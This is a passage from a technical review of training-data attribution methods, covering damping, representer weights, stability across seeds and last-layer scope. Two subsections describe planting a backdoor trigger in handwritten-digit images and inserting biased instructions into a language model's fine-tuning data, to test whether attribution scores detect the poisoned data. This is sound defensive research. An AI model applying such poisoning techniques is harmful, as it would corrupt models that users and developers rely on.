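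The rule was tested on six combinations of model, data and projection size, from logistic regression on MNIST to a transformer trained on piano music. The damping it selected generally gave a good LDS, often close to the best available, and the rule also worked for TRAK. Setting the damping to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently. The rule is well worth using for predicting the effects of training on random subsets. It is less useful for estimating the effect of one deletion, because it was validated only against the LDS.

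A better solver can also reduce the need for tuning. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues report that the same simple heuristics for setting ASTRA's parameters worked in all their experiments. Ordinary iterative solvers need more careful tuning, partly because stopping them early adds implicit damping.

### Small effects of damping in some tests

Damping mattered less in some recent experiments. As damping rose from 0.005 to 0.1 in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, ordinary influence scores for small networks were only somewhat less stable than scores that include interactions between examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tried damping values of 0.01 and 0.1 on a language model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. They ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced a grammatical test sentence than its ungrammatical counterpart,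 then counted how many of the top ten contained the relevant construction, such as a reflexive pronoun.

Averaged over four constructions, the proportion rose from 55.4 to 56.1 percent with EK-FAC and from 55.0 to 55.9 percent with K-FAC. The two methods also ranked sentences almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97.

This test can miss large changes in the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues also tried an implementation that compresses the gradient of each test sentence. Among training sentences that contained the construction, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the other implementations. Yet the proportion of relevant sentences in its top ten was at most 6 percentage points below the best, because replacing one sentence that contains a reflexive pronoun with another doesn't change the count. A user can probably ignore the choice of damping in this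 range when checking whether the model draws on reflexive pronouns, but not when identifying which sentences mattered most.

### Why λ changes the representer ranking

RPS needs no damping, but refitting the last layer requires a value of λ. Sui and colleagues ran it on one CIFAR-10 test image with four values of λ. These are the IDs of the training images it ranked highest.

| λ | Top image | Second | Third |
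|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4622 | 1612 | 4947 |
| 0.0001 | 1499 | 3291 | 3749 |
| 0.01 | 4275 | 3291 | 1499 |
| 0.1 | 4275 | 3749 | 3112 |

The list for the smallest λ shares no training images with the other three. This result is for only one test image, but the formula gives good reason to expect the same problem elsewhere.

Changing λ can change the ranking of the representer weights because it changes the residuals, which here are the gaps between the new probabilities and the old ones. The residuals change because the refit shrinks the last-layer weights by an amount that depends on λ. If the residuals stayed the same, changing λ would multiply every representer weight by the same number and preserve their ranking.

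Consider two training images of the same class in a network with a single sigmoid output. The original network gives image A a probability of 0.99995 and image B a probability of 0.6. For simplicity, suppose the refit shrinks every logit by the same percentage.

| Shrinkage of the logits | Fall in A's probability | Fall in B's probability | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000005 | 0.00097 | B, by about 190 times |
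| 50% | 0.0070 | 0.050 | B, by about 7 times |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.090 | A, by about 3 times |
| 100% | 0.49995 | 0.10 | A, by about 5 times |

With a small λ, the logits barely shrink. A's probability hardly changes because the sigmoid is almost flat at its logit, so uncertain images like B get larger weights. With a large λ, the new probabilities all approach 0.5, so the probabilities of confident images like A change more and those images get the larger weights. Strengthening the penalty on the last layer therefore switches the method from favouring borderline images to favouring typical ones.

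Each value of λ therefore leads to an explanation of a different refitted layer. Checking that the layer still makes the original network's predictions helps rule out large values. For example, the 90 percent reduction in the logits shown in the table would be easy to spot. The check is less useful for choosing among small values, because they may all reproduce the predictions well but give different weights.

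Small values of λ also require a more precise refit, because they magnify the error from any leftover gradient. The multiplier is 5 at λ = 0.1 and 50,000 at λ = 0.00001. The smallest λ therefore changes the original network least but makes the decomposition hardest to compute accurately.

### Why one list can serve a whole class

Even at a fixed λ, RPS tends to return the same list of training examples for every test input in a class, as it did for four of Sui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test images. It also returned the same three training reviews, in the same order, for two different positive film reviews.

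A representer value is the product of four numbers:

$$\alpha_i\, f_i^\top f_t = \alpha_i\,\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert f_t\rVert\cos(f_i,f_t).$$

The length of the test features, $\lVert f_t\rVert$, is the same for every training example, so it cannot affect the ranking. The ranking depends on the test image only through the cosine, because the remaining factor, $\alpha_i\lVert f_i\rVert$, is the same for every test image.

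Suppose $\alpha_i\lVert f_i\rVert$ is 10 for one training image and 1 for another. If the cosine between the first image's features and those of the test images in a class ranges from 0.8 to 0.9, the first image contributes between 8 and 9 times $\lVert f_t\rVert$. The second contributes at most $\lVert f_t\rVert$, even if its features point in the same direction as the test image's, so the first ranks higher for every test image in the class.

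The same few training images are likely to rank highest for many different test images when their residuals are much larger than the rest and the images in each class have similar features. In a network that distinguishes horses from cars, Sui and colleagues found that a training image's rank closely followed the part of its score that does not depend on the test image.

A list of influential training images for a whole class can still be useful, for example to find odd images that affect many predictions. Presenting it as the reason for a single prediction is misleading.

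### RPS-LJE brings back the inverse Hessian

Sui and colleagues designed a replacement, RPS-LJE (LJE stands for local Jacobian expansion), to fix both problems. It explains the original last layer without refitting it, so λ does not appear.

For a network with a single logit, let $w$ be the trained last-layer weights. The method takes one small step of gradient ascent, which makes the loss slightly worse and gives nearby weights $w^*$. Let $r_i^*$ be the residuals and $H^*$ the last-layer Hessian at $w^*$. If the gradient at $w$ is close to zero, a first-order expansion around $w^*$ gives

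$$0 \approx \frac1n\sum_i r_i^* f_i + H^*(w-w^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \approx w^* - \frac1n\sum_i (H^*)^{-1} r_i^* f_i .$$

The right-hand side is one step of Newton's method, which corrects the small error that the ascent step introduced. Taking the dot product with the test features $f_t$ and dividing the $w^*$ term equally among the $n$ training examples gives each example's share of the logit:

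$$s_i = \underbrace{\frac1n\, f_t^\top w^*}_{\text{equal slice}} \;\underbrace{-\;\frac{r_i^*}{n}\, f_t^\top (H^*)^{-1} f_i}_{\text{individual part}} .$$

Sui and colleagues write this as a weight $\alpha_i$ times the similarity $f_i^\top f_t$, to match the form of a representer value. To fit the equal slice into this form, however, they divide by the vector $f_i$, an operation with no standard meaning. The inverse Hessian also sits between $f_t$ and $f_i$ and in general cannot be moved outside their dot product, so the individual part is a curvature-adjusted similarity, like the one in an influence score.

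In fact, it is almost exactly a last-layer influence score. The table sets the two side by side.

| | Last-layer influence on the loss | RPS-LJE |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $-r_t\,r_i\,f_t^\top H^{-1}f_i$ | $\frac1n f_t^\top w^* - \frac{r_i^*}{n}f_t^\top (H^*)^{-1}f_i$ |
| Test residual | Multiplies every score | Absent |
| Equal slice | None | Same for every training example |
| Weights used | Trained weights $w$ | Nearby weights $w^*$ |

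The slice is the same for every training example, so it cannot change the order of the signed scores. If the ascent step is tiny, $r_i^*$ and $H^*$ are nearly the same as at the trained weights, so RPS-LJE ranks training examples in nearly the same order as last-layer influence on the logit.

The examples that Sui and colleagues display support this. For three test images, they show the top four positive and top four negative training images from each method. RPS-LJE shares 22 of its 24 images with influence functions, while the original RPS shares only one.

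The shares also have a drawback for dividing up a prediction. Suppose two training examples have features 1 and 2, both have a target of 1, the loss is half the squared error, and there is no penalty. The best weight is 0.6, so the model predicts 0.6 for a test input with feature 1, and the Hessian is 2.5. If the ascent step moves the weight to 0.59, the scores are as follows.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Sum |
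|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slice | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.59 |
| Individual part | 0.082 | −0.072 | 0.01 |
| RPS-LJE share | 0.377 | 0.223 | 0.60 |
| Influence estimate of the fall on removal | 0.080 | −0.080 | 0 |

The RPS-LJE shares add up to the prediction, but when the step is small, almost all of the total comes from the equal slices. This is because the individual parts add up only to the change in the logit between $w^*$ and $w$. With 50,000 training images and a logit of 10, each image's equal slice is about 0.0002, whatever the image shows. The influence estimate is the informative part of RPS-LJE, and the equal slices mainly make the shares add up to the prediction.

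RPS-LJE produces different lists for the four test images that had previously shared the same list. When Sui and colleagues varied the ascent step size by a factor of 20 for one image, the top three entries in its list stayed the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd say the method's rankings are more meaningful because its weights depend less on each training example's loss.

They also write that it does not assume a stationary point. Sui and colleagues do assume one, at least approximately, and name early stopping as a case where this assumption can fail. If the gradient $g$ at the trained weights is not zero, the expansion omits a term $(H^*)^{-1}g$, which can be large in flat directions. In the original RPS, the corresponding error is $g/(2\lambda)$.

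The inverse Hessian also makes damping necessary again. Sui and colleagues assume that the loss is strictly convex in the last-layer weights, and suggest damping when it is not. A softmax loss is never strictly convex in these weights, because adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the loss unchanged. Training examples that the network fits confidently also add very little curvature in other directions. So although the method removes λ, the user still has to choose δ.

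Heavily damped scores rank training examples much as representer values do, so the examples with the largest residuals can dominate the list for a whole class. This is the problem RPS-LJE was meant to solve. Influence functions and representer methods thus both have a setting that can change which training examples rank highest. Anyone who reports the highest-ranked examples should state the setting and check which of them remain when it is ten times smaller or larger.

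## Whether the scores survive retraining with another seed

Even with damping and λ fixed, scores can change from one training run to the next. Karthikeyan and Søgaard compared this variation across influence functions, RPS and several other methods.

### How well two networks agree

The experiment used small convolutional networks trained with weight decay on two easy tasks. One was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 MNIST images. The other was to tell the letter A from B, using about 800 images from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. The networks classified at least 95 percent of images correctly.

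Karthikeyan and Søgaard compared pairs of networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in batch size. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image with both networks and correlated the two lists of scores. They averaged the results over the test images and over the six pairs among four networks. They also measured the overlap between the top tenths of the two lists, which would be 10 percent by chance.

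The table shows the Pearson correlations for MNIST and how much of the top tenth is shared by networks that differ in their initial weights. The gradient dot product is an influence score without the inverse Hessian, and the gradient cosine is that dot product divided by the gradients' lengths.

| Score | Initial weights | Data order | Batch size | Shared top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.147 | 19% |
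| Influence functions | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.011 | 26% |
| TracIn | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.739 | 56% |
| RPS | 0.862 | 0.972 | 0.936 | 62% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 0.933 | 0.901 | 59% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.955 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 55% |

On CoMNIST, the correlations between runs never exceeded 0.014 for influence functions and leave-one-out effects. For RPS, they were between 0.63 and 0.70, but the rank correlations were about 0.9. This suggests that a few large values changed a lot while the order of the rest stayed mostly the same.

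By this measure, RPS is far more stable than influence functions. But leave-one-out effects, which are measured by retraining, are almost as unstable as influence scores. If an example's true effect changes from run to run, an accurate estimate must change with it. The instability of influence functions (0.023) therefore doesn't prove that they are wrong, and the representer values from RPS are too stable (0.862) to track the leave-one-out effects of a particular run.

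### What a high correlation can hide

With two classes, the label alone can produce a high correlation. As the derivation of RPS showed, a representer value is usually positive for training examples with the predicted label and negative for the others. Suppose a score is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus random noise that is different in every run and has a standard deviation of 0.4. The correlation between two runs is then

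$$\frac{1}{1+0.4^2} = 0.86,$$

the same as for RPS across initialisations, although this score contains no information about which images within a class matter.

The overlap in the top tenth better shows what RPS adds to the label. Two runs of the artificial score would share only 20 percent of their top tenth, because each would pick at random from the half of the images with the right label. RPS runs shared 62 percent, so RPS does repeat some of its ranking within a class. However, Sui and colleagues found that RPS often returns the same list for every test image in a class, and such a list could repeat across seeds without explaining any particular image. A useful control would correlate the scores for two test images of the same class in one network. If that correlation were as high as the one between networks, the agreement between networks would be weak evidence that RPS explains individual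 predictions.

Scores can correlate strongly across initialisations and still disagree about which examples rank highest. For the gradient cosine on CoMNIST, the correlation was 0.963, but the two lists shared only 35 percent of their top tenth.

Comparing influence functions with the gradient dot product helps locate the cause of their instability. The dot product uses the same networks and gradients but omits the inverse Hessian, and its scores have a correlation of 0.782 across initialisations, compared with 0.023 for influence functions. The inverse Hessian gives the most weight to flat directions, where the network's position depends more on chance. With enough damping, influence scores become proportional to the gradient dot product, so their correlation on these networks would approach 0.782.

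Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the damped Hessian exactly, which rules out solver error, but small changes in damping changed the scores a lot. The near-zero correlations are therefore specific to a particular choice of damping. They also come from networks small enough for exact inversion, on tasks so easy that removing one image in 1,000 hardly matters. On harder tasks, individual examples might have larger and more repeatable effects.

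The influence scores were not entirely random, since two runs shared 26 percent of their top tenth. The same images may have large scores in every run, but with signs that change. If the same fifth of the images always had the largest scores in absolute value and each sign were random, the overall correlation would be zero, but two runs would still share about half of their top tenth.

### Finding the images behind a backdoor

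Because leave-one-out effects were so unstable, Karthikeyan and Søgaard proposed a different test of accuracy. They planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a wrong answer chosen in advance. For MNIST, they added a small trigger to 100 training images of 0s and relabelled them as 1s, so that the network learned to associate the trigger with the label 1. They then added the trigger to 100 test images of 0s. For these test images, a good method should give the poisoned training images higher scores than clean 0s or clean 1s. A score that reflects only the label would fail, because clean 1s have the same label as the poisoned images.

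When each method's scores were averaged over 20 networks, all the methods picked out the poisoned images on MNIST. On CoMNIST, where the trigger turned an A into a B, TracIn and the gradient cosine succeeded, while influence functions, RPS and the gradient dot product failed.

The three methods that failed all multiply by the training example's residual at the end of training. If the network has learned the trigger well, the poisoned images have residuals near zero and therefore low scores, even if they strongly influenced the network earlier in training. The gradient cosine divides by the gradient's length, which removes the effect of a small residual. TracIn adds up gradient products from earlier checkpoints, when the residuals were still large. This explanation fits which methods passed, but Karthikeyan and Søgaard do not test it.

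Their results only partly support their description of the least sensitive methods as the worst performers. Stability across seeds did not predict whether a method would find the poisoned data. The gradient cosine had the highest correlation in all six comparisons and passed on both datasets. RPS was also stable but failed on CoMNIST, and influence functions were unstable and also failed.

The test compares group averages, so it does not show how many poisoned images would appear in a top-ten list. Scores from single networks varied widely around those averages. The test also does not measure how accurately a method estimates the effect of removing an image. When 100 images carry the same trigger, removing one barely weakens the backdoor, so a method could correctly estimate a tiny effect for each image and still fail to flag the group.

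### One trained network or the average over many

Investigating one decision requires estimating how a training example affected a particular trained network, whereas data cleaning requires estimating the example's average effect across seeds, given the same data, architecture and training procedure.

Write the score of example $i$ in a run with seed $\omega$ as

$$s_i(\omega) = m_i + e_i(\omega),$$

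where $m_i$ is the average over seeds and $e_i(\omega)$ is the part specific to that run. If the run-specific parts are independent and equally variable, the correlation between two runs is

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)+\mathrm{Var}(e)} .$$

If $R$ is low, we can learn little about the recipe from one run. But $e_i(\omega)$ is not necessarily an error, because an example can have a real effect in one run that it would not have in another.

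Averaging scores over $k$ runs reduces the run-specific part. The correlation between two such averages, from separate sets of runs, should be

$$R_k=\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}.$$

Karthikeyan and Søgaard compared two separate sets of 20 networks, varying both the initial weights and the data order. The table shows their MNIST results beside the predictions from this formula.

| Score | Two single networks | Predicted for averages of 20 | Measured for averages of 20 |
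|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | 0.896 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| TracIn | 0.811 | 0.988 | 0.939 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.238 | 0.862 | 0.595 |
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 0.139 | 0.005 |

RPS behaves almost exactly as the formula predicts, so its run-specific part acts like ordinary noise, and averaging 20 networks is enough to remove it. Leave-one-out effects also become more consistent, but their rank correlation is only 0.13, so the agreement probably comes from a few images with large effects. On CoMNIST, averaging 20 leave-one-out runs produced no agreement.

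The averaged influence scores did not agree at all, which is stronger evidence against influence functions than the instability of single runs. If the scores had accurately estimated the leave-one-out effects in each network, their averages should have agreed about as well as the averaged leave-one-out effects did. A few networks with very flat directions may have produced scores so large that they dominated the averages, which more damping might prevent.

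Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining should not be the gold standard for deep networks. They point out that removing an example changes every later state of the network, so the difference in final loss combines the example's own effect with changes in how the network learns from the other examples. This is a reason not to treat a single leave-one-out result as a fixed property of an example, but those later changes should be included when the question is what would happen without the example.

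Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete and removed single examples from the training data. In individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was near zero. But when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual means approached 0.9. Removing a single example therefore does change the average output, and a method can predict that change, but checking the prediction takes a lot of compute. Training with 200 seeds for each of 1,000 removed examples would take 200,000 runs.

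### Exact influence within a fixed run

Ilyas and Engstrom designed their method, MAGIC, for questions about one network. They start from the error in predicting how a network would behave after training on a reduced dataset. Let $f$ be the actual output, which depends on the seed, and $\hat f$ the prediction. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

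A better attribution method can reduce only the first term, because the variance comes from the seed and no score based on the data can predict it. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the variance by fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness. With these fixed, the question of how a particular run would have ended with different data has an exact answer.

MAGIC computes influence scores by working backwards through training. It starts with the derivative of the test output with respect to the final parameters. At each earlier step it reloads the network and the batch, calculates how the weight on each example affected the output through that step, and carries the derivative one step further back. Summing these effects over all steps gives the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight. Unlike the textbook influence formula, this calculation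 doesn't use an inverse Hessian or require the parameters to be at a minimum of the loss.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B. When they removed random sets of 1 percent of the fine-tuning data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they increased the share removed to as much as 20 percent, because a derivative describes only small changes.

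The method takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, and must be repeated for every test example. That suits an investigation of one important decision, but not a search through thousands of predictions. The method also requires smooth training, in which a small change in an example's weight does not greatly change the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand can fix this, but the method then ignores whatever the network learned in those steps.

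*MathaMAGICal* gives the clearest evidence that a score accurate for one run can be useless for another. The researchers trained a language model with 152 million parameters on web text and synthetic arithmetic, and used MAGIC to score blocks of training text over periods of 100 steps. They tested the scores by removing random sets of blocks and retraining from the same checkpoint. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four periods and at least 0.99 in three. But when they scored the same blocks in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09.

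These correlations are as low as those Karthikeyan and Søgaard found for influence functions, even though retraining had confirmed the scores within each run. Agreement across seeds therefore cannot be used to test whether the scores are accurate for a single network.

The exact calculation is also numerically unstable. Over the full training run of a smaller, 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent at each step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4 percent per step compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, well past the single-precision limit of about 10³⁸, and 44.7 percent of the scores overflowed. Clipping the derivative kept the scores finite but, as with the numerical fix for the zeros on CIFAR-10, did not make them informative. Their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another.

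Patterns for whole types of data did carry over between runs. Worked arithmetic examples and isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176 were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 percent of blocks, at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data. This would happen if a block's score were consistently large but its sign changed between runs, as may have happened with the influence scores on MNIST. Deletion showed that the types differ in overall value. The model solved none of 200 test problems without worked examples, 126 without isolated facts, and 148 after random deletion.

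### Effects on the distribution of trained networks

Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the distribution of networks that training on a dataset can produce. They show that influence functions can estimate how removing an example changes this distribution, without the usual assumption that the training loss has a unique minimum.

Suppose someone has trained many networks on the full dataset. For each one, with parameters $\theta$, the influence formula gives the shifted parameters

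$$\theta' = \theta+\frac1n H^{+}\nabla L(z_i;\theta),$$

where $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian only in directions with non-zero curvature. Each network is shifted according to its own gradient and Hessian. Under the conditions of the theorem, the shifted networks approximate a sample of networks trained without example $z_i$.

The proof tracks the derivative of the parameters through stochastic gradient descent, much as MAGIC does. If the step sizes shrink suitably and training settles at local minima, this derivative approaches the influence formula, except for a component along completely flat directions that depends on the history of the run. In the concrete-strength experiment, that component had little effect on the test output, and the predictions of the two methods had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

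The distributional account gives influence functions a different target from the one Bae and colleagues proposed, a network held close to its current predictions. The target is still retraining, but only the collection of retrained networks has to match. A score from one network is then one draw, so estimating the average effect requires scores from several networks. The theorem also assumes that non-zero curvatures stay well away from zero and that the removed example's gradient has no component along the completely flat directions. Networks with many nearly flat directions may not meet these conditions, and damping would change the shift.

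When training is random, removing an example can leave the average prediction almost unchanged but make predictions much less consistent from run to run, so the effect on variance matters too. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the training data by how much their removal changed the mean of the output, and again by how much it changed the variance. For a small network on MNIST, the top tenths of the two rankings shared only 11 percent of their subsets, about what chance would give. When the LDS averages over seeds, it tests only how well a method predicts the change in the mean. Every method they tested on the change in variance did poorly except differentiation through training.

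*f-INE* illustrates why the choice matters for cleaning data. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise has no effect, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will train once should remove the first example, while someone who will train many networks and keep the best should remove the second.

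The method treats influence as a statistical test. Imagine looking at a network's output and trying to decide whether the training data included a given example. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of wrongly deciding that it was absent, and $\beta$ the probability of wrongly deciding that it was present. The influence is

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Error rates of 5 and 20 percent give $\mu = 2.5$. If the output contains no information about the example, an $\alpha$ of 5 percent comes with a $\beta$ of 95 percent, and $\mu$ is zero. An effect must therefore stand out from the variation between runs to count as influence.

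Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the researchers estimate it from one run, using a second network to help cancel shared trends. At regular points in training, they compare the test example's gradient with the gradients of random batches that include the training example and batches that don't. However, the network has trained on that example in both cases. The procedure measures how much the training example's gradient stands out from that of ordinary data, and it relies on a theorem about combining many similar training steps to connect this with retraining.

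The researchers added 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden to the data for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The top 20 percent of the *f-INE* ranking contained more than 60 percent of these instructions, compared with 44 percent for LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models. Over three seeds, the *f-INE* scores also varied 64 percent less than the LESS scores, relative to their size. The greater stability did not come from returning a fixed list regardless of the data, since detection improved too.

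### Why a recent study found the opposite order

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues reported in *From Behavior to Provenance* (October 2026) that influence functions were the most stable method they tested. They studied a tabular foundation model, a network that learns from many small tables how to classify the rows of a new one. They trained it on 5,000 synthetic tasks and scored each task for its effect on performance across 22 real datasets. They then removed the 500 highest-ranked tasks, retrained from scratch, and measured the fall in ROC-AUC, which reflects how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

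| Score | Rank correlation between variants | Fall in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.012 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.004 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | −0.002 |

Removing 500 random tasks lowered ROC-AUC by 0.004, so only influence functions did clearly better than chance.

Unlike RPS, representation similarity does not include the representer weight. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's two-class experiments, that weight contains the sign of the label and probably accounts for much of the agreement between networks. The 0.70 therefore does not show how stable RPS would be on this model.

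The high figure for influence functions has several possible causes. One is averaging. Each score covers a whole task, not a single image, and its effect on 22 datasets, not on one prediction. Suppose that the scores for each dataset alone had a correlation of 0.2 between runs, with the same underlying ranking for every dataset and independent noise. Averaging over 22 datasets would raise the correlation to

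$$\frac{22\times 0.2}{1+21\times 0.2}=0.85 .$$

Real datasets will not fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows that scores for average performance can be stable even when scores for single predictions are not.

The comparison also covers different seeds and different checkpoints. Two checkpoints from one run share most of their history, so they should agree better than two separately trained networks. The Hessian differs as well. Bouadi and colleagues used an approximate inverse, and if the approximation limits how much flat directions contribute, it moves the scores towards the gradient dot product, which was already stable on MNIST.

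Bouadi and colleagues also removed tasks to test whether the scores predict changes in performance as well as being consistent. Removing the top 5 percent of tasks by influence lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013. Random removal lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the bottom 5 percent raised it by 0.003. These differences are small and come from one small model, but they suggest that influence functions can provide useful information about a training recipe when the target is average performance.

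The stability increased further, from a correlation of 0.85 to 0.91, when Bouadi and colleagues added up the influence scores by the mechanism that had generated each task, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut. The difference in stability between individual examples and whole types of data was much larger in *MathaMAGICal*.

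## What a last-layer score leaves out

As the example of the tiger photograph showed, a representer value gives a training example no credit for its part in shaping the features. Suppose that training without some example would change the last-layer weights from $w$ to $w'$ and a test example's features from $f_t$ to $f_t'$. The logit would change by

$$w'^\top f_t' - w^\top f_t = (w'-w)^\top f_t + w'^\top (f_t'-f_t).$$

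The first term comes from the new weights and the second from the new features. A last-layer score omits the second term. It also only approximates the first, because $w'$ depends on the training examples' features, which retraining would also change. An influence score restricted to the last layer has the same gap.

### An example that taught the network a feature

The gap should matter most for an example that the network learned from early in training and now fits perfectly. A small change to the earlier one-feature example shows this. Each input now has two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a lower layer combines them into the feature $f = x_1 + v x_2$. The network learns the weight $v$, which starts at zero. The prediction is $\theta f$, with the same squared-error loss and penalty on $\theta$ as before.

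Example 1 has inputs (1, 0) and example 2 has inputs (0, 1), and both have a target of 1. Training ends at $\theta = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, so the features are 1 and 2, as before, and example 2 again has a residual of zero. Only example 2 contributed a loss gradient for $v$ during training, because example 1's second input is zero.

For a test input of (0, 0.5), the feature is 1 and the prediction is 0.5. If example 2 had not been in the training set, $v$ and the prediction would both have stayed at zero.

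| Example 2's effect on the test prediction of 0.5 | Value |
|---|---|
| Representer value | 0 |
| Fall on removal, estimated by last-layer influence | 0 |
| Fall on removal, estimated by whole-network influence | 0 |
| Actual fall when training continues from the trained weights | 0 |
| Actual fall when training starts again from scratch | 0.5 |

Example 1 gets a representer value of 0.5, which equals the whole prediction, although it had no direct effect on the weight that makes the prediction possible.

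Extending the influence score to the whole network does not help here, even though the objective has a unique minimum and a positive definite Hessian, as the textbook derivation requires. The gradient of example 2's loss is proportional to its residual, which is zero, so the gradient is zero with respect to every parameter. The score correctly predicts that nothing would change if training continued from the current weights without example 2, because no remaining example would change $v$.

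A method can credit example 2 only by using earlier checkpoints, as TracIn does. Suppose training starts at $\theta = 0.5$ and $v = 0$. Example 2 then has a residual of −1, and the gradient of its loss with respect to $v$ is −0.5, so TracIn over all parameters captures its effect. TracIn restricted to $\theta$ gives it a score of zero at this checkpoint, because its feature is still zero. At the end of training, a whole-network influence score has an advantage over a last-layer score for examples that still have a residual, because they can still change the lower layers.

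### How much the last layer misses in a real network

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured how much learning takes place below the last layer. They trained 4,000 ResNet-50 networks on random 70 percent subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so each photograph was in the training data of some networks but not others. A photograph's memorisation value is the rate at which networks trained on it predict its label correctly, minus the rate for networks not trained on it. A value near 1 means that networks get the photograph right only if they trained on it. Of the 50,000 training photographs, 18,099 had a value above 0.25.

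Feldman and Zhang cut the training time by a factor of 720 by training one network on all the photographs, freezing its features, and training only a new last layer on each subset. The number of photographs with a memorisation value above 0.25 fell from 18,099 with full training to 38. The last layer had more than 200,000 weights, which gave it plenty of capacity to memorise labels, but little memorisation was necessary because training on all the photographs had already moved the features of unusual ones close to those of others in their class.

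This is strong evidence against using a last-layer score to estimate the effect of leaving an example out of training. The experiment retrained the last layer instead of approximating the result of retraining, so even a perfect last-layer influence score would have missed nearly all of these effects.

The effects that a last-layer score misses also matter for test predictions. With full retraining, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photograph raised the accuracy on a test photograph of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. Removing the training photographs in these pairs cut accuracy on the 888 affected test photographs from 72 to 45 percent. With frozen features, they found 457 pairs above the same threshold, but the photographs in most of these pairs did not look alike, and the two methods' influence estimates differed greatly. This result is weaker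 evidence about typical photographs, because removing one has little effect on any layer.

An experiment in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained networks on data that included mislabelled examples. They then reset one layer to its initial weights and retrained it on only correctly labelled examples, with the other layers frozen. The networks still predicted the wrong labels for many of the mislabelled examples, so the frozen layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels. If the networks had forgotten the wrong labels, the result would have been inconclusive, because the reset layer might have been essential or might simply have settled at a different minimum.

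### Rescaling the features

Last-layer influence scores and representer values both miss learning in the lower layers, but they respond differently to a change in how the network represents its features. One such change multiplies the feature vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and the last-layer weights by $A^{-1}$. The two cancel, so the network gives the same output for every input.

Take a network with a single logit and no penalty or damping, and assume that its last-layer Hessian $H$ is invertible. The residuals stay the same, each $f$ becomes $Af$, and $H$ becomes $AHA^\top$. The similarity in the influence score becomes

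$$(Af_t)^\top (AHA^\top)^{-1}(Af_i) = f_t^\top A^\top A^{-\top}H^{-1}A^{-1}A f_i = f_t^\top H^{-1}f_i ,$$

so the influence score does not change. The similarity in a representer value becomes $f_t^\top A^\top A f_i$, which is the same as before for every pair of examples only if $A$ is a rotation or reflection.

Suppose a test image has features (1, 1) and two training images, P and Q, have features (2, 1) and (1, 3). We then triple the first feature and divide its last-layer weight by three.

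| Training image | Similarity to the test image before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 19 |
| Q | 4 | 12 |

In any ReLU network, tripling the weights and bias that feed one unit and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the network's behavior unchanged. If training examples P and Q have the same representer weight, this change moves P above Q in the ranking. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have different representer rankings. In practice, the representer weights would change as well. The last-layer weight on the tripled feature is a third as large, so the L2 penalty restrains it less when RPS refits the layer.

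One defence of RPS is that training produced the original scale, which may reflect how the network learned. That is a reason to treat a representer value as describing one particular set of weights, not the function the network computes. Influence functions are only partly better. Damping does not adjust to the scale of the features, so a damped score can also change when they are rescaled.

### Published comparisons that do not test scope

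A fair test of scope would compare a score that covers the whole network with the same score restricted to the last layer. The best-known comparisons between influence functions and RPS do not do this. Yeh and colleagues used only the last layer for both methods in the rhinoceros comparison. They also compared how well the two methods find mislabelled pictures of cars and horses, but they used logistic regression, which has no lower layers to leave out.

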